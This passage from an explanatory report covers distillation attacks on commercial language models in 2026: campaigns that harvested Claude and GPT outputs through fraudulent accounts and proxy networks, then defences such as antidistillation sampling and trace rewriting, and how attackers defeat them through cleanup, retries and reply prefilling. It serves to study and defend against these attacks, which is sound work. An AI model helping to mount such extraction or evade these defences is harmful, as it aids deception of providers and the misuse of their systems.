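An attacker who can't match the victim's base can still adapt the training text to their own. *TraceForge* (2026) reports that students gained 3.7 and 7.1 points more from reasoning written in the style of their own model family than from the teacher's own reasoning, with the same questions and answers in both cases. This small gain in skill probably reduces fidelity somewhat, because the student is no longer trained on the teacher's own wording.

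Panigrahi and colleagues found in their maths experiment that the most capable teacher isn't necessarily the best one. So a company that can try several commercial models as teachers for its own base has a reason to do so, and the disclosures of 2026 suggest that some companies used more than one.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of exchanging more than 16 million questions and answers with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), names seven Chinese companies, including those three.

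| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Reasoning, grading of answers |
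| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, cybersecurity skills |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Training data from coding sessions |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | Coding, tool use |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | Recorded exchanges for training |

All these counts come from Anthropic, cover periods of different lengths, and can overlap with other announcements. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Some of those are presumably among the 151 million reported for May to July, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

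Even so, Alibaba's reported total is about 750 times the 200,000 answers used in the GAD experiment. If its exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would come to 151 billion tokens, about a thousand times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues tried. That would be much closer to the amount they thought broad imitation would need.

The exchange counts measure how much these companies used Claude, and some of that use didn't produce answers for their models to imitate. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct the software environments in which coding sessions had taken place.

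The US government has made broader claims. ASIS reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China in an April memo of a deliberate campaign against American models. The fullest official account is a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies, all of which except StepFun were also on Anthropic's September list. The agencies say that these companies drew on versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

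The advisory lists many teacher models and skills but gives no data for checking them, and some entries are puzzling. It says that DeepSeek used 12 listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period and months after R1's first release, so they could have helped only with later versions, if at all. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to download.

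OpenAI described a smaller case at the end of September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said the aim was to obtain the reasoning hidden from its models' final answers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that there were 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the activity on 28 July. OpenAI linked a core group of them to people working for Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the link and told Johnson's publication that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

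### Is it theft?

Both sides agree that distillation itself is ordinary. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate method. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The American companies object to the lack of permission and to the deception they say was involved.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the September advisory as groundless and without legal basis. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run *Global Times*, that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies on these grounds. The Chinese government had already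 made a similar accusation against US AI firms in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points to prominent American developers who also build products on Chinese open models, as Cursor did with Kimi. This shows how much the two industries depend on each other, but it's a poor parallel for the alleged campaigns because Moonshot chose to publish Kimi's weights, whereas Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

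Other critics question the word "theft". In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make its new model Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts replied that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. On that view, a customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers has broken a contract but hasn't stolen anything. The argument doesn't address Anthropic's separate allegation that the services supplying access used stolen payment cards and credentials, which would be wrong whatever the customer did with the answers.

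The accused companies have said little in these accounts. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June accusation. The article relies instead on Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the claims an attempt to hold back a competitor. Anthropic also named SenseTime three months later.

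Shen quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who wrote that Fable 5 came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument against Fable 5 having shaped most of K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It doesn't rule out a short round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers near the end of training, or much longer use of older Claude models.

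The American accounts are also hard to reconcile on this point. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted significant amounts of Fable 5 data for K3. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is Zhipu's. CyberScoop noted that when Kratsios made the original accusation, he didn't explain how the government knew.

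### How much did the copying contribute?

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these companies depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models. Chinese models have been catching up, which supports this claim but has other possible explanations. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American technology and security think tank SCSP, compares each country's best models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 was 5 points.

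The agencies themselves say the campaigns were already under way while the gap was growing. The campaigns may still have slowed its growth. SCSP, which is sympathetic to the accusers, admits that benchmarks alone can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

The direct test of how much the collected exchanges helped would be to train the same base with and without them. Only the accused companies have both the base and the exchanges they kept. An American company could try a similar test with another base. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and that the gains can spread to subjects the exchanges barely cover.

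This last claim contradicts the 2023 result, in which clones improved only on skills that their training data covered well. Reasoning traces and stronger bases might explain the difference, since better general reasoning could help with many subjects. Anthropic hasn't published the scores or named the bases it used, so readers can't tell how far its result would apply to Qwen or Kimi.

Gudibande and colleagues trained models far weaker than ChatGPT to imitate it, and imitation could not make up the difference. Moonshot and Alibaba have some of the strongest base models outside the American companies, so they are better placed to benefit from Claude's answers. But they would also have built good models without those answers, which makes it even harder to tell how much the answers helped.

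### Fidelity in the disclosed campaigns

None of the disclosures reports how often a resulting model gives the same answers as the model it allegedly copied. They mostly describe attempts to acquire capabilities. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company would have reason to switch if it wanted the best available answers, but not if it was trying to reproduce one particular model.

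Using several teachers also limits how closely the student can match each one. Suppose two teachers agree on 80% of questions. On the other 20%, a student can match at most one of them, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%. A student of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok might become more capable than a student of Claude alone while resembling Claude less.

Where Claude only graded the student's work, the student may have learned some of Claude's standards without its wording. Refusals may not carry over at all. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards against misuse do not pass to models distilled from it, which makes sense if the collected exchanges are mainly successful coding and reasoning. Such a student could be very capable and still respond differently from Claude to nearly every dangerous request.

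Outsiders could measure some of this, because several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. They could ask Kimi and Claude the same questions and count matching answers. To attribute the matches to a campaign, they would also need to know how often the two models would have agreed without it. Public web text contains many chatbot answers, and two strong models will often agree because both are right. Comparing an older Kimi with a newer one would help a little, but the newer model differs in many other ways.

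Such a test would have to run on the downloaded weights. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. If so, a researcher who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service during those days might have found close agreement with Claude simply because some of the answers came from Claude.

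## Changing the answers so that copies turn out worse

A model's owner can't control what customers do with its answers, but can change the answers before sending them. Anti-distillation means changing them so that a clone trained on them turns out worse. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, state the aim as two conditions. If $A$ is the task score and a tilde marks a model after the change, the owner wants

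$$A(f_{\text{clone}}) - A(\tilde f_{\text{clone}}) > \delta, \qquad A(f_{\text{victim}}) - A(\tilde f_{\text{victim}}) \le \varepsilon$$

with $\delta$ large and $\varepsilon$ small, so that the clone loses a lot and honest users lose little. The two conditions conflict, because a clear, correct answer is useful to a customer and a cloner alike. A good defence has to find something in the answers that matters more for training than for reading.

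### Tilting the choice of each token

Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed the best-known method, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. The owner doesn't know which model an attacker will train, so the method uses a small model as a stand-in for the clone. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*.

Let $\phi$ be the stand-in's weights and $g$ the gradient of its loss on a small set of answers, which the owner computes once in advance. Moving the weights along $g$ makes the stand-in worse. Training on a token $v$ after the text $x$ moves the weights in the direction that makes $v$ more likely. To a first approximation, the effect of that training on the stand-in's loss is proportional to

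$$\Delta(v) = g \cdot \nabla_\phi \log P_\phi(v\mid x) \approx \frac{\log P_{\phi+\epsilon g}(v\mid x) - \log P_{\phi-\epsilon g}(v\mid x)}{2\epsilon}$$

If $\Delta(v)$ is positive, learning $v$ would make the stand-in worse. The owner can estimate it for each next token by running two slightly altered copies of the stand-in and comparing their probabilities. At the usual sampling temperature of 1, the victim then draws its token from

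$$\tilde P(v\mid x) \propto P_{\text{vic}}(v\mid x)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)}$$

Suppose the victim would choose between two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The second token's weight rises from 0.30 to 0.82, so its probability becomes 54%, and the victim now chooses it more often than the first. If both tokens lead to a correct solution, the reader loses nothing, but sometimes the second token is a mistake.

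The strength setting $\lambda$ controls this trade-off. At zero, the victim samples normally. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, examined settings at which the victim still got at least 70% of the GSM8K school maths problems right. In the original evaluation, settings in this range lowered the clone's accuracy by about 40% and the victim's by 20%, a loss few paying customers would accept.

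The answers also read badly. Ma and colleagues had a language model rate maths solutions from 1 to 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability. The originals averaged 4.01 and those from antidistillation sampling 2.71. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) report in *Antidistillation is Cheap* that 19% of the method's responses had no final answer and 10% fell into repetition. Running the stand-in alongside the victim also slowed generation from 21.5 to 14.6 tokens per second.

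### Retraining the victim or rewriting its answers

DOGe, which Li, Tan and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a stand-in only while the owner fine-tunes the victim's last layer. The fine-tuning aims to preserve the victim's task performance while pushing its probabilities as far as possible from the stand-in's, as measured by KL divergence. The resulting model generates each token as fast as before, but the owner can't adjust the strength of the defense without retraining.

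DOGe's answers scored only 2.40 in Ma and colleagues' ratings. On 20 maths problems, Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that the altered victim model wrote an average of 1,465 tokens per answer, against 247 for the original, so the whole job took more than five times as long. Much of the extra text was degenerate. A clone trained on these answers could still reach 91% accuracy, because the early part of each answer remained sound.

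Ma and colleagues left the victim model unchanged and had a second language model rewrite each solution before the customer saw it. In the simplest version, they told the second model to make the solution unhelpful for distillation but keep the correct final answer. For a stronger version, another model proposed instructions over five rounds. The team scored each instruction by training three stand-in models on 100 rewritten solutions and measuring how far their accuracy fell. The highest-scoring instruction was to use obscure, formal and densely technical language.

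The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of clones trained on the original solutions, on the rewritten ones and on final answers alone.

| Test and clone | Original solutions | Rewritten solutions | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-1B | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
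| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

Rewriting removed nearly all the benefit a clone gets from training on the victim's reasoning. The victim's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the rewriter, a much larger model, corrected some of the victim's mistakes. With a rewriter the same size as the victim, the Llama-3.2-3B clone scored 30.2%, compared with 8.6% with the larger rewriter. The strongest protection therefore requires running a second large model on every answer.

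Honest users may lose more than these figures suggest. The winning instruction is to make the reasoning hard for non-specialists to follow, which makes the solutions less useful to a pupil who wants to learn how to solve the problem. The rewritten solutions still scored 3.83 for quality, but the language model that rated them may tolerate jargon better than a pupil would.

### When the attacker's base is not the stand-in

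A defence tuned to one stand-in might fail against a clone built on a different model. The results so far suggest that much of the protection remains in that case, though not always all of it.

The original evaluation of antidistillation sampling used a stand-in from one model family (Qwen2.5-3B) and a clone from another (Llama-3.2-3B). Ngo and Chattopadhyay ran a similar test with Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-8B as the clones, using a small Qwen2.5 model as the stand-in in antidistillation sampling and a small Gemma model as the stand-in in DOGe. Both defences still lowered the clones' scores by about as much as Ngo and Chattopadhyay's own method, which lowered them by roughly 6% to 11%.

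Ma and colleagues used two Qwen models and a Gemma as stand-ins, so the Qwen2.5-1.5B clone had a relative among them and the two Llama clones did not. With rewritten answers, the Qwen clone lost 82% of its accuracy on GSM8K and the Llama clones lost 80% and 85%, so having a relative among the stand-ins made no visible difference.

The most direct test comes from Fang and colleagues, whose defence is for APIs that return probabilities. Their starting point is conditional mutual information, written $I(X;Z\mid Y)$. It measures how much the victim's logits $Z$ reveal about the preceding text $X$ to someone who already knows the correct next token $Y$. This is the extra information that makes soft labels worth having. The defence multiplies the logits by a matrix $M = I + AB$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices like those in LoRA. The owner trains $A$ and $B$ to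 minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_M = -\log \tilde P_{\text{vic}}(Y\mid X) + \lambda \cos(g, \tilde g)$$

The first term keeps the correct token likely. In the second, $g$ and $\tilde g$ are the gradients that a stand-in would receive from the original and the altered logits, and the loss falls as they point further apart. Their cosine similarity started at 1 and settled around −0.2, so the gradient from the altered logits ended up pointing slightly against the original one. Fang and colleagues don't prove that separating the gradients reduces the mutual information, so the evidence for it is experimental.

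They tested two instruction-tuned stand-ins, each with 3 billion parameters, and clones that started from the base versions of the same models. The table shows how many points of accuracy each lost, averaged here over the four training methods they tried.

| Test and model family | Clone starts from the stand-in | Clone starts from its raw version |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
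| MMLU, Qwen2.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

In the first row, moving to the closest possible relative removed three quarters of the protection, but in two other rows it made no difference. The defence can therefore work without an exact guess of the attacker's checkpoint, though a correct guess can help a great deal. Training on logits requires a shared tokenizer, so every clone came from the stand-in's family and no unrelated base was tested.

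An owner who has fine-tuned a public model can make a good guess at the attacker's model by using the same base as the stand-in. The defence would then be strongest against a well-informed attacker who started from that base. Such an attacker might do better with another model, which would reverse the usual advantage of knowing the base. None of these experiments tested this, and none started a clone from the victim's own base.

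### Defences that need no stand-in

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by changing only the random numbers used to sample each answer. Normally, a model uses fresh random numbers for every request. Under this defence, the provider groups questions by meaning, counts how many questions each account has asked in each group, and uses the group and the count to determine the random numbers.

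Every account's first question about percentages therefore uses the same random numbers, and every account's second uses another set. A customer with one account gets answers as varied and accurate as before, but an attacker who spreads similar questions over many accounts keeps getting nearly the same answer.

An attacker uses $K$ accounts to ask $T$ questions each. The bound on the gap between the clone's training error and its error on new questions normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. If the questions fall into $N$ groups, the defence replaces $1/\sqrt{KT}$ with $1/\sqrt{NT}$ and adds a term for differences within groups. When $N$ is much smaller than $K$, adding accounts hardly helps the attacker.

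Diao and colleagues had a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answer each question in ten different wordings and trained smaller models on the answers. In 70% of cases, questions in the same group shared their random numbers. The table shows the clones' accuracy in per cent.

| Test and clone | Before training | Ordinary sampling | Lossless sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
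| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval (code), Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

The defence removed between 19% and 44% of the gain from training. It worked on clones from three families without using a model of any of them. However, the attacker in this test asked for ten versions of everything, and shared randomness does the most damage in that case. Diao and colleagues expect less protection against broad copying, where the questions fall into many more groups. The method also can't work if the victim always returns its most likely token.

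The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 resemble the attack this defence is meant for. They used thousands of accounts and, as Diao and colleagues point out, concentrated on a few valuable skills such as reasoning, tool use and coding. A research group that tests a model through many accounts would also see less variety, so Diao and colleagues suggest giving such groups separate access.

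Ngo and Chattopadhyay's style steering instead changes how the victim writes, and only for customers whom the provider already suspects. The owner has the victim answer 200 questions normally and again in an awkward style, then averages the difference between its internal activations in the two cases. This gives a direction $\hat v$ of length 1 for that style. For a suspect customer, the owner adds some of it to the activation $h$ at each token, with $\alpha$ setting the strength:

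$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v$$

The victim writes in one of four styles: informal thinking aloud, digression into an unrelated subject, a wrong start followed by a correction, or heavy jargon. The provider varies the style between requests. Generation speed hardly changes, and preparing all four styles took under five minutes.

When the victim, Gemma 3 12B, answered in a mixture of styles, GSM8K accuracy fell by about 9% to 11% for three clones from different families, and by 6% to 7% for the strongest clone, Qwen3-8B. The effect on multiple-choice tests was much smaller. Digressions alone lowered one clone's accuracy by up to 32%, yet the victim was more accurate on those problems with digressions than with any other style.

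The protection depends on detecting the attacker. When only half the training answers had an altered style, the clone did about as well as when none did. The protection also disappeared when an attacker had a capable language model rewrite the answers as plain solutions. Answers from three of the four styles then became easier to learn from, apparently because those styles had made the victim write longer and more detailed answers.

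This also casts some doubt on whether trace rewriting is robust. Ma and colleagues report that paraphrasing the rewritten solutions harmed the clone further, but they used a weak, sentence-level paraphraser. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defence withstood a light paraphrase but failed against the stronger model.

### What broader comparisons found

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine simpler defences on one pair of Qwen models. Qwen3-14B was the victim, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on its answers to 10,000 prompts. Three defences paraphrased the answers, with different degrees of freedom. Three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. One removed the reasoning, and two cut answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

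Jiang measured mathematics with MATH-500, programming with HumanEval+ and conversation with MT-Bench, where a language model marks the answers out of 10. The table shows the strongest version of each defence. Its last column gives the share of the victim's MATH-500 score that customers would lose.

| Change to the answers | Clone, MATH-500 (%) | Clone, HumanEval+ (%) | Clone, MT-Bench | Victim's loss, MATH-500 (%) |
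|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 0 |
| Freest paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.9 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 23.5 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 83.9 |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 13.0 |

Across nine defences and three tests, only one of the 27 results shows substantial protection. Removing the reasoning more than halved the clone's maths score. In the other 26 results, the clone kept at least 93% of the score it had with no defence. Wrong answers harmed honest users more than they harmed the clone.

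The exception is hard to interpret because removing the victim's reasoning also cut the victim's own MATH-500 score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the reasoning after the victim has finished shouldn't change its final answer, so the procedure probably often removed or garbled the answer too. If so, the clone learned from many unusable maths answers, and its low score isn't due only to the missing reasoning.

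The main results also leave out the clone's score before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was a capable model, and if it could already do most of this work, the defences had little improvement to prevent.

Liu and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark tested antidistillation sampling, DOGe and trace rewriting against several attacks with 1,000 queries each. Antidistillation sampling suppressed QEDKS, the attack that builds its own follow-up questions, but barely affected SeqKD and SODA. DOGe also had mixed results. Trace rewriting harmed the clones more consistently, but only modestly.

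Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to how each attack uses the answers. For example, SeqKD imitates them directly, while SODA turns them into pairs of better and worse answers. A change that disrupts one kind of training may have little effect on another.

Trace rewriting had only a modest effect here, even though it lowered clones' scores by up to 61 points in Ma and colleagues' experiments. The choice of tests may explain much of the difference. Ma and colleagues trained on maths solutions and tested on maths, where the clone has to write out its own reasoning. Liu and colleagues used questions on many subjects and mostly multiple-choice tests, in which the clone writes nothing. A clone that has learned to give muddled explanations can still pick the right option.

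### How the assumed attacker changes the verdict

Most of these evaluations assume an attacker who asks each question once and trains on every answer. Libon and colleagues reused the victim, stand-in and clone models and the 5,231 maths questions from the original evaluation of antidistillation sampling, and changed only what the attacker could do. Their results cover the settings at which the victim keeps at least 70% accuracy.

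| What the attacker can do | Effect on the clone |
|---|---|
| Ask each question once and train on the raw answers | Loses up to about 40% of its accuracy; at stronger settings, does worse than before training |
| Also clean up the collected text | Does better than before training at every setting |
| Also ask twice as many queries as there are questions | Recovers almost fully at the three weakest settings |
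| Ask as often as an honest user who retries wrong answers | Recovers almost fully at the stronger settings |
| Also fix the opening of each reply through the API | Gains about 5 more points; with more queries, recovers almost fully at every setting |

Cleaning up the text needs no extra queries or special access, so the original evaluation overstated the protection even under its own assumptions. The fourth row shows a more general problem for defences that make some answers wrong. Honest users will ask again when they get a bad answer, and a provider that allows this also lets attackers do the same. Worse answers also increase the number of queries that counts as normal use.

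These tests used school maths problems with known solutions, so the attacker could tell which answers to ask for again. It would be harder to tell with legal advice or an essay.

The last row depends on whether the provider lets customers supply the opening words of a reply. DeepSeek's API does, while Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the same defence could work behind one company's API and fail behind another's. Libon and colleagues argue that every claim of protection should specify the number of queries, the number of distinct questions and the features of the API.

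### Withholding part of the answer

An owner can also leave useful information out instead of disguising it. Many providers have already restricted access to token probabilities. Fang and colleagues' measure suggests that withholding them should be the ideal defence against training on soft labels, because $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ falls to zero if the victim returns only its chosen token and that token is correct.

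The attacker loses little in practice. On GSM8K, adding the victim's unaltered probabilities to the dataset's worked solutions as training data raised the score by at most 5.7 points, and sometimes lowered it for the Llama clones. This fits the earlier experiments in which hiding probabilities made little difference.

Altered probabilities can hurt a clone more than missing ones, but only if the attacker keeps training on them. In one of Fang and colleagues' GSM8K tests, altering the probabilities cut a Qwen2.5-1.5B clone's score from 62.9% to 51.0%. The clone scored 58.8% when trained on the worked solutions alone, without probabilities.

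Withholding reasoning is more promising for mathematics. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 74.9% on GSM8K after learning from full solutions and 6.1% after learning from final answers. Part of that gap comes from teaching the clone to answer without working through the problem. Jiang suggests an attacker could recover some of the loss by having the clone produce its own reasoning. Removing the reasoning did not protect programming skill in Jiang's tests, probably because the code itself shows how to solve the problem.

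According to Libon and colleagues, OpenAI shows customers only a summary of the reasoning in its o-series models, and Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. Summaries don't change the final answer, but they prevent customers from checking each step. Attackers now also try to obtain the hidden reasoning itself, as OpenAI's account of the July 2026 campaign shows. Libon and colleagues also report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes a measure that adds descriptions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions.

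### Varying the adapter and hiding the base

The defences described so far change or withhold the output of one fixed model. Wang and colleagues, who developed the StolenLoRA attack, also explored deploying a varied set of adapters to protect image classifiers fine-tuned with LoRA. They describe this as a preliminary defence that could reduce such attacks.

If different requests go to different adapters, the attacker's training data comes from several models, and no single clone can match them all where they disagree. The adapters would have to disagree fairly often for this to matter. BERT-type models retrained with a new random seed agreed on about 98% of film reviews, so training several adapters on the same easy task might achieve little. Making the adapters differ more would give honest users less consistent answers.

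Hiding the base has no downside for honest users, but it would probably do little to stop an attacker who only wants a cheap substitute. StolenLoRA did lose 25 points on average with a different backbone. However, a real attacker could choose the strongest model available, which in the BERT experiments more than made up for not matching the victim's base.

Keeping the base model secret might help more against an attacker who wants to reproduce the victim's particular mistakes, since in some of the image experiments, clones agreed more with the victim when they shared its backbone. But the base may be hard to hide, because behavioural tests can often identify a lightly fine-tuned model's family.

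Hiding which encoder was used matters most when the owner has left a public encoder unchanged and trained only the last layer, because an attacker who knows the encoder can then copy the classifier exactly. Even then, fine-tuning the encoder would be better than relying on secrecy, because it prevents an exact copy and improves accuracy.

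## Detecting copying and proving it afterwards

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to detect it. It can ask whether a customer is collecting outputs to train a clone, whether a finished model learned from those outputs, and whether a finished model descends from the provider's weights. Only the provider can investigate the first question, because it concerns the provider's own traffic. The other two concern a model someone else built, and the answer is often yes to one and no to the other.

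| Suspect model | Did it learn from the victim's answers? | Does it descend from the victim's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| A clone trained on the victim's answers | Yes | No |
| A stolen copy of the victim, trained further | Not necessarily | Yes |
| An independent model fine-tuned from the victim's public base | No | No, but the two share an ancestor |

An accurate test of descent should therefore show that a clone does not descend from the victim, even though an accurate test of what it learned from should show that it learned from the victim's outputs. For the same reason, a mark hidden in the victim's weights can't expose a clone. *Watermark Basins* (2026) points out that this method only works if the suspect is a model the owner marked, and the owner never trained the clone.

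Models fine-tuned independently from the same base are most at risk of being falsely identified as copies. If two companies separately fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, their models will share much of their knowledge and many of their mistakes, so a test that only measures similarity can produce a false positive.

### Filtering odd questions and planting wrong answers

Krishna and colleagues tried two early defences on their BERT victims. The first was a classifier that separated genuine task inputs from attack queries, so that the API could give random answers to the attack queries. They trained it on their own Wikipedia-based queries. On test sets that were half genuine inputs and half attack queries, its accuracy was 99.3% on MNLI, a three-way inference task, and 98.8% on SQuAD. It did about as well on strings of random words, which it had not seen in training. When the attack queries were genuine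 inputs with their words shuffled, its accuracy was 87.4% on MNLI and 99.7% on SQuAD.

In real traffic, attacks are much rarer than in these test sets. Suppose one query in a thousand is an attack, and the filter misclassifies 1% of attacks and 1% of honest queries. A million queries would then produce about 990 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. The filter could also flag honest customers who ask about an unfamiliar subject. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend the filter only for tasks where attackers can't easily collect real questions. Later attackers could use a language model to write natural questions.

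In a variation, the victim had learned to mark some questions as unanswerable, and it did so for 97.2% of the nonsense queries. This lowered the clone's F1 to 48.8, compared with the victim's 80.4. But the attacker can see this defence, and Krishna and colleagues expected it only to slow an attack.

The second defence was to return a wrong answer to 0.1% of queries, chosen at random (about 390 for MNLI and 88 for SQuAD), and keep a record of those queries. A clone that memorises the wrong answers can later be recognised because it repeats them. The MNLI clone repeated 52.8% of the planted answers after three passes over the data and 87.2% after ten. A clone trained without planted answers gave the same wrong answers only 2.8% of the time. Both clones had the same base and the same victim, so a shared base can't explain the difference.

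On SQuAD, the clone repeated 5.7% of the planted answers after three passes over the training data and 74.7% after ten. Many recent attacks make only one or two passes, so their clones might memorise too little for this test to work. The defence also doesn't prevent copying, and it can't detect a clone that the attacker keeps private. Krishna and colleagues add that an attacker who expects planted answers can produce a clone without the mark.

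### Watching the traffic

Later detectors look at groups of queries instead of judging each one alone. PRADA checks whether the distances between a customer's queries follow the pattern expected of ordinary use. SEAT looks for too many pairs of similar queries. A third detector uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of how far apart two collections are. If $x$ and $x'$ are queries from the customer, $y$ and $y'$ are queries from ordinary traffic, and $k$ is the similarity between two queries, then

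$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where each bar means an average over pairs. The result is near zero when the customer's queries resemble ordinary traffic as much as they resemble one another.

In their October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested all three detectors on batches of 50 queries. SeqKD takes its questions from a fixed pool, while QEDKS builds them from templates and follow-ups.

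| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Ordinary batches wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

MMD and SEAT caught every batch of QEDKS traffic, but no detector caught more than one of the 20 SeqKD batches. Most of SeqKD's questions were real messages to chatbots, so little distinguished them from ordinary traffic. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because they come from only four ordinary batches. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all ordinary batches would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

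These detectors also need enough queries from the same customer. The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed queries for collecting training data with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

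Anthropic therefore looked for connections between accounts, such as shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and synchronised timing. To identify the companies behind them, it used IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's public product plans. Other firms sometimes confirmed that they had seen the same users.

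This is evidence about who sent the queries and what they collected. Outsiders can't check it without the logs, and Anthropic has not published a false-alarm rate. The logs alone also can't show that the answers were used to train a particular model.

### Testing a model for an inherited watermark

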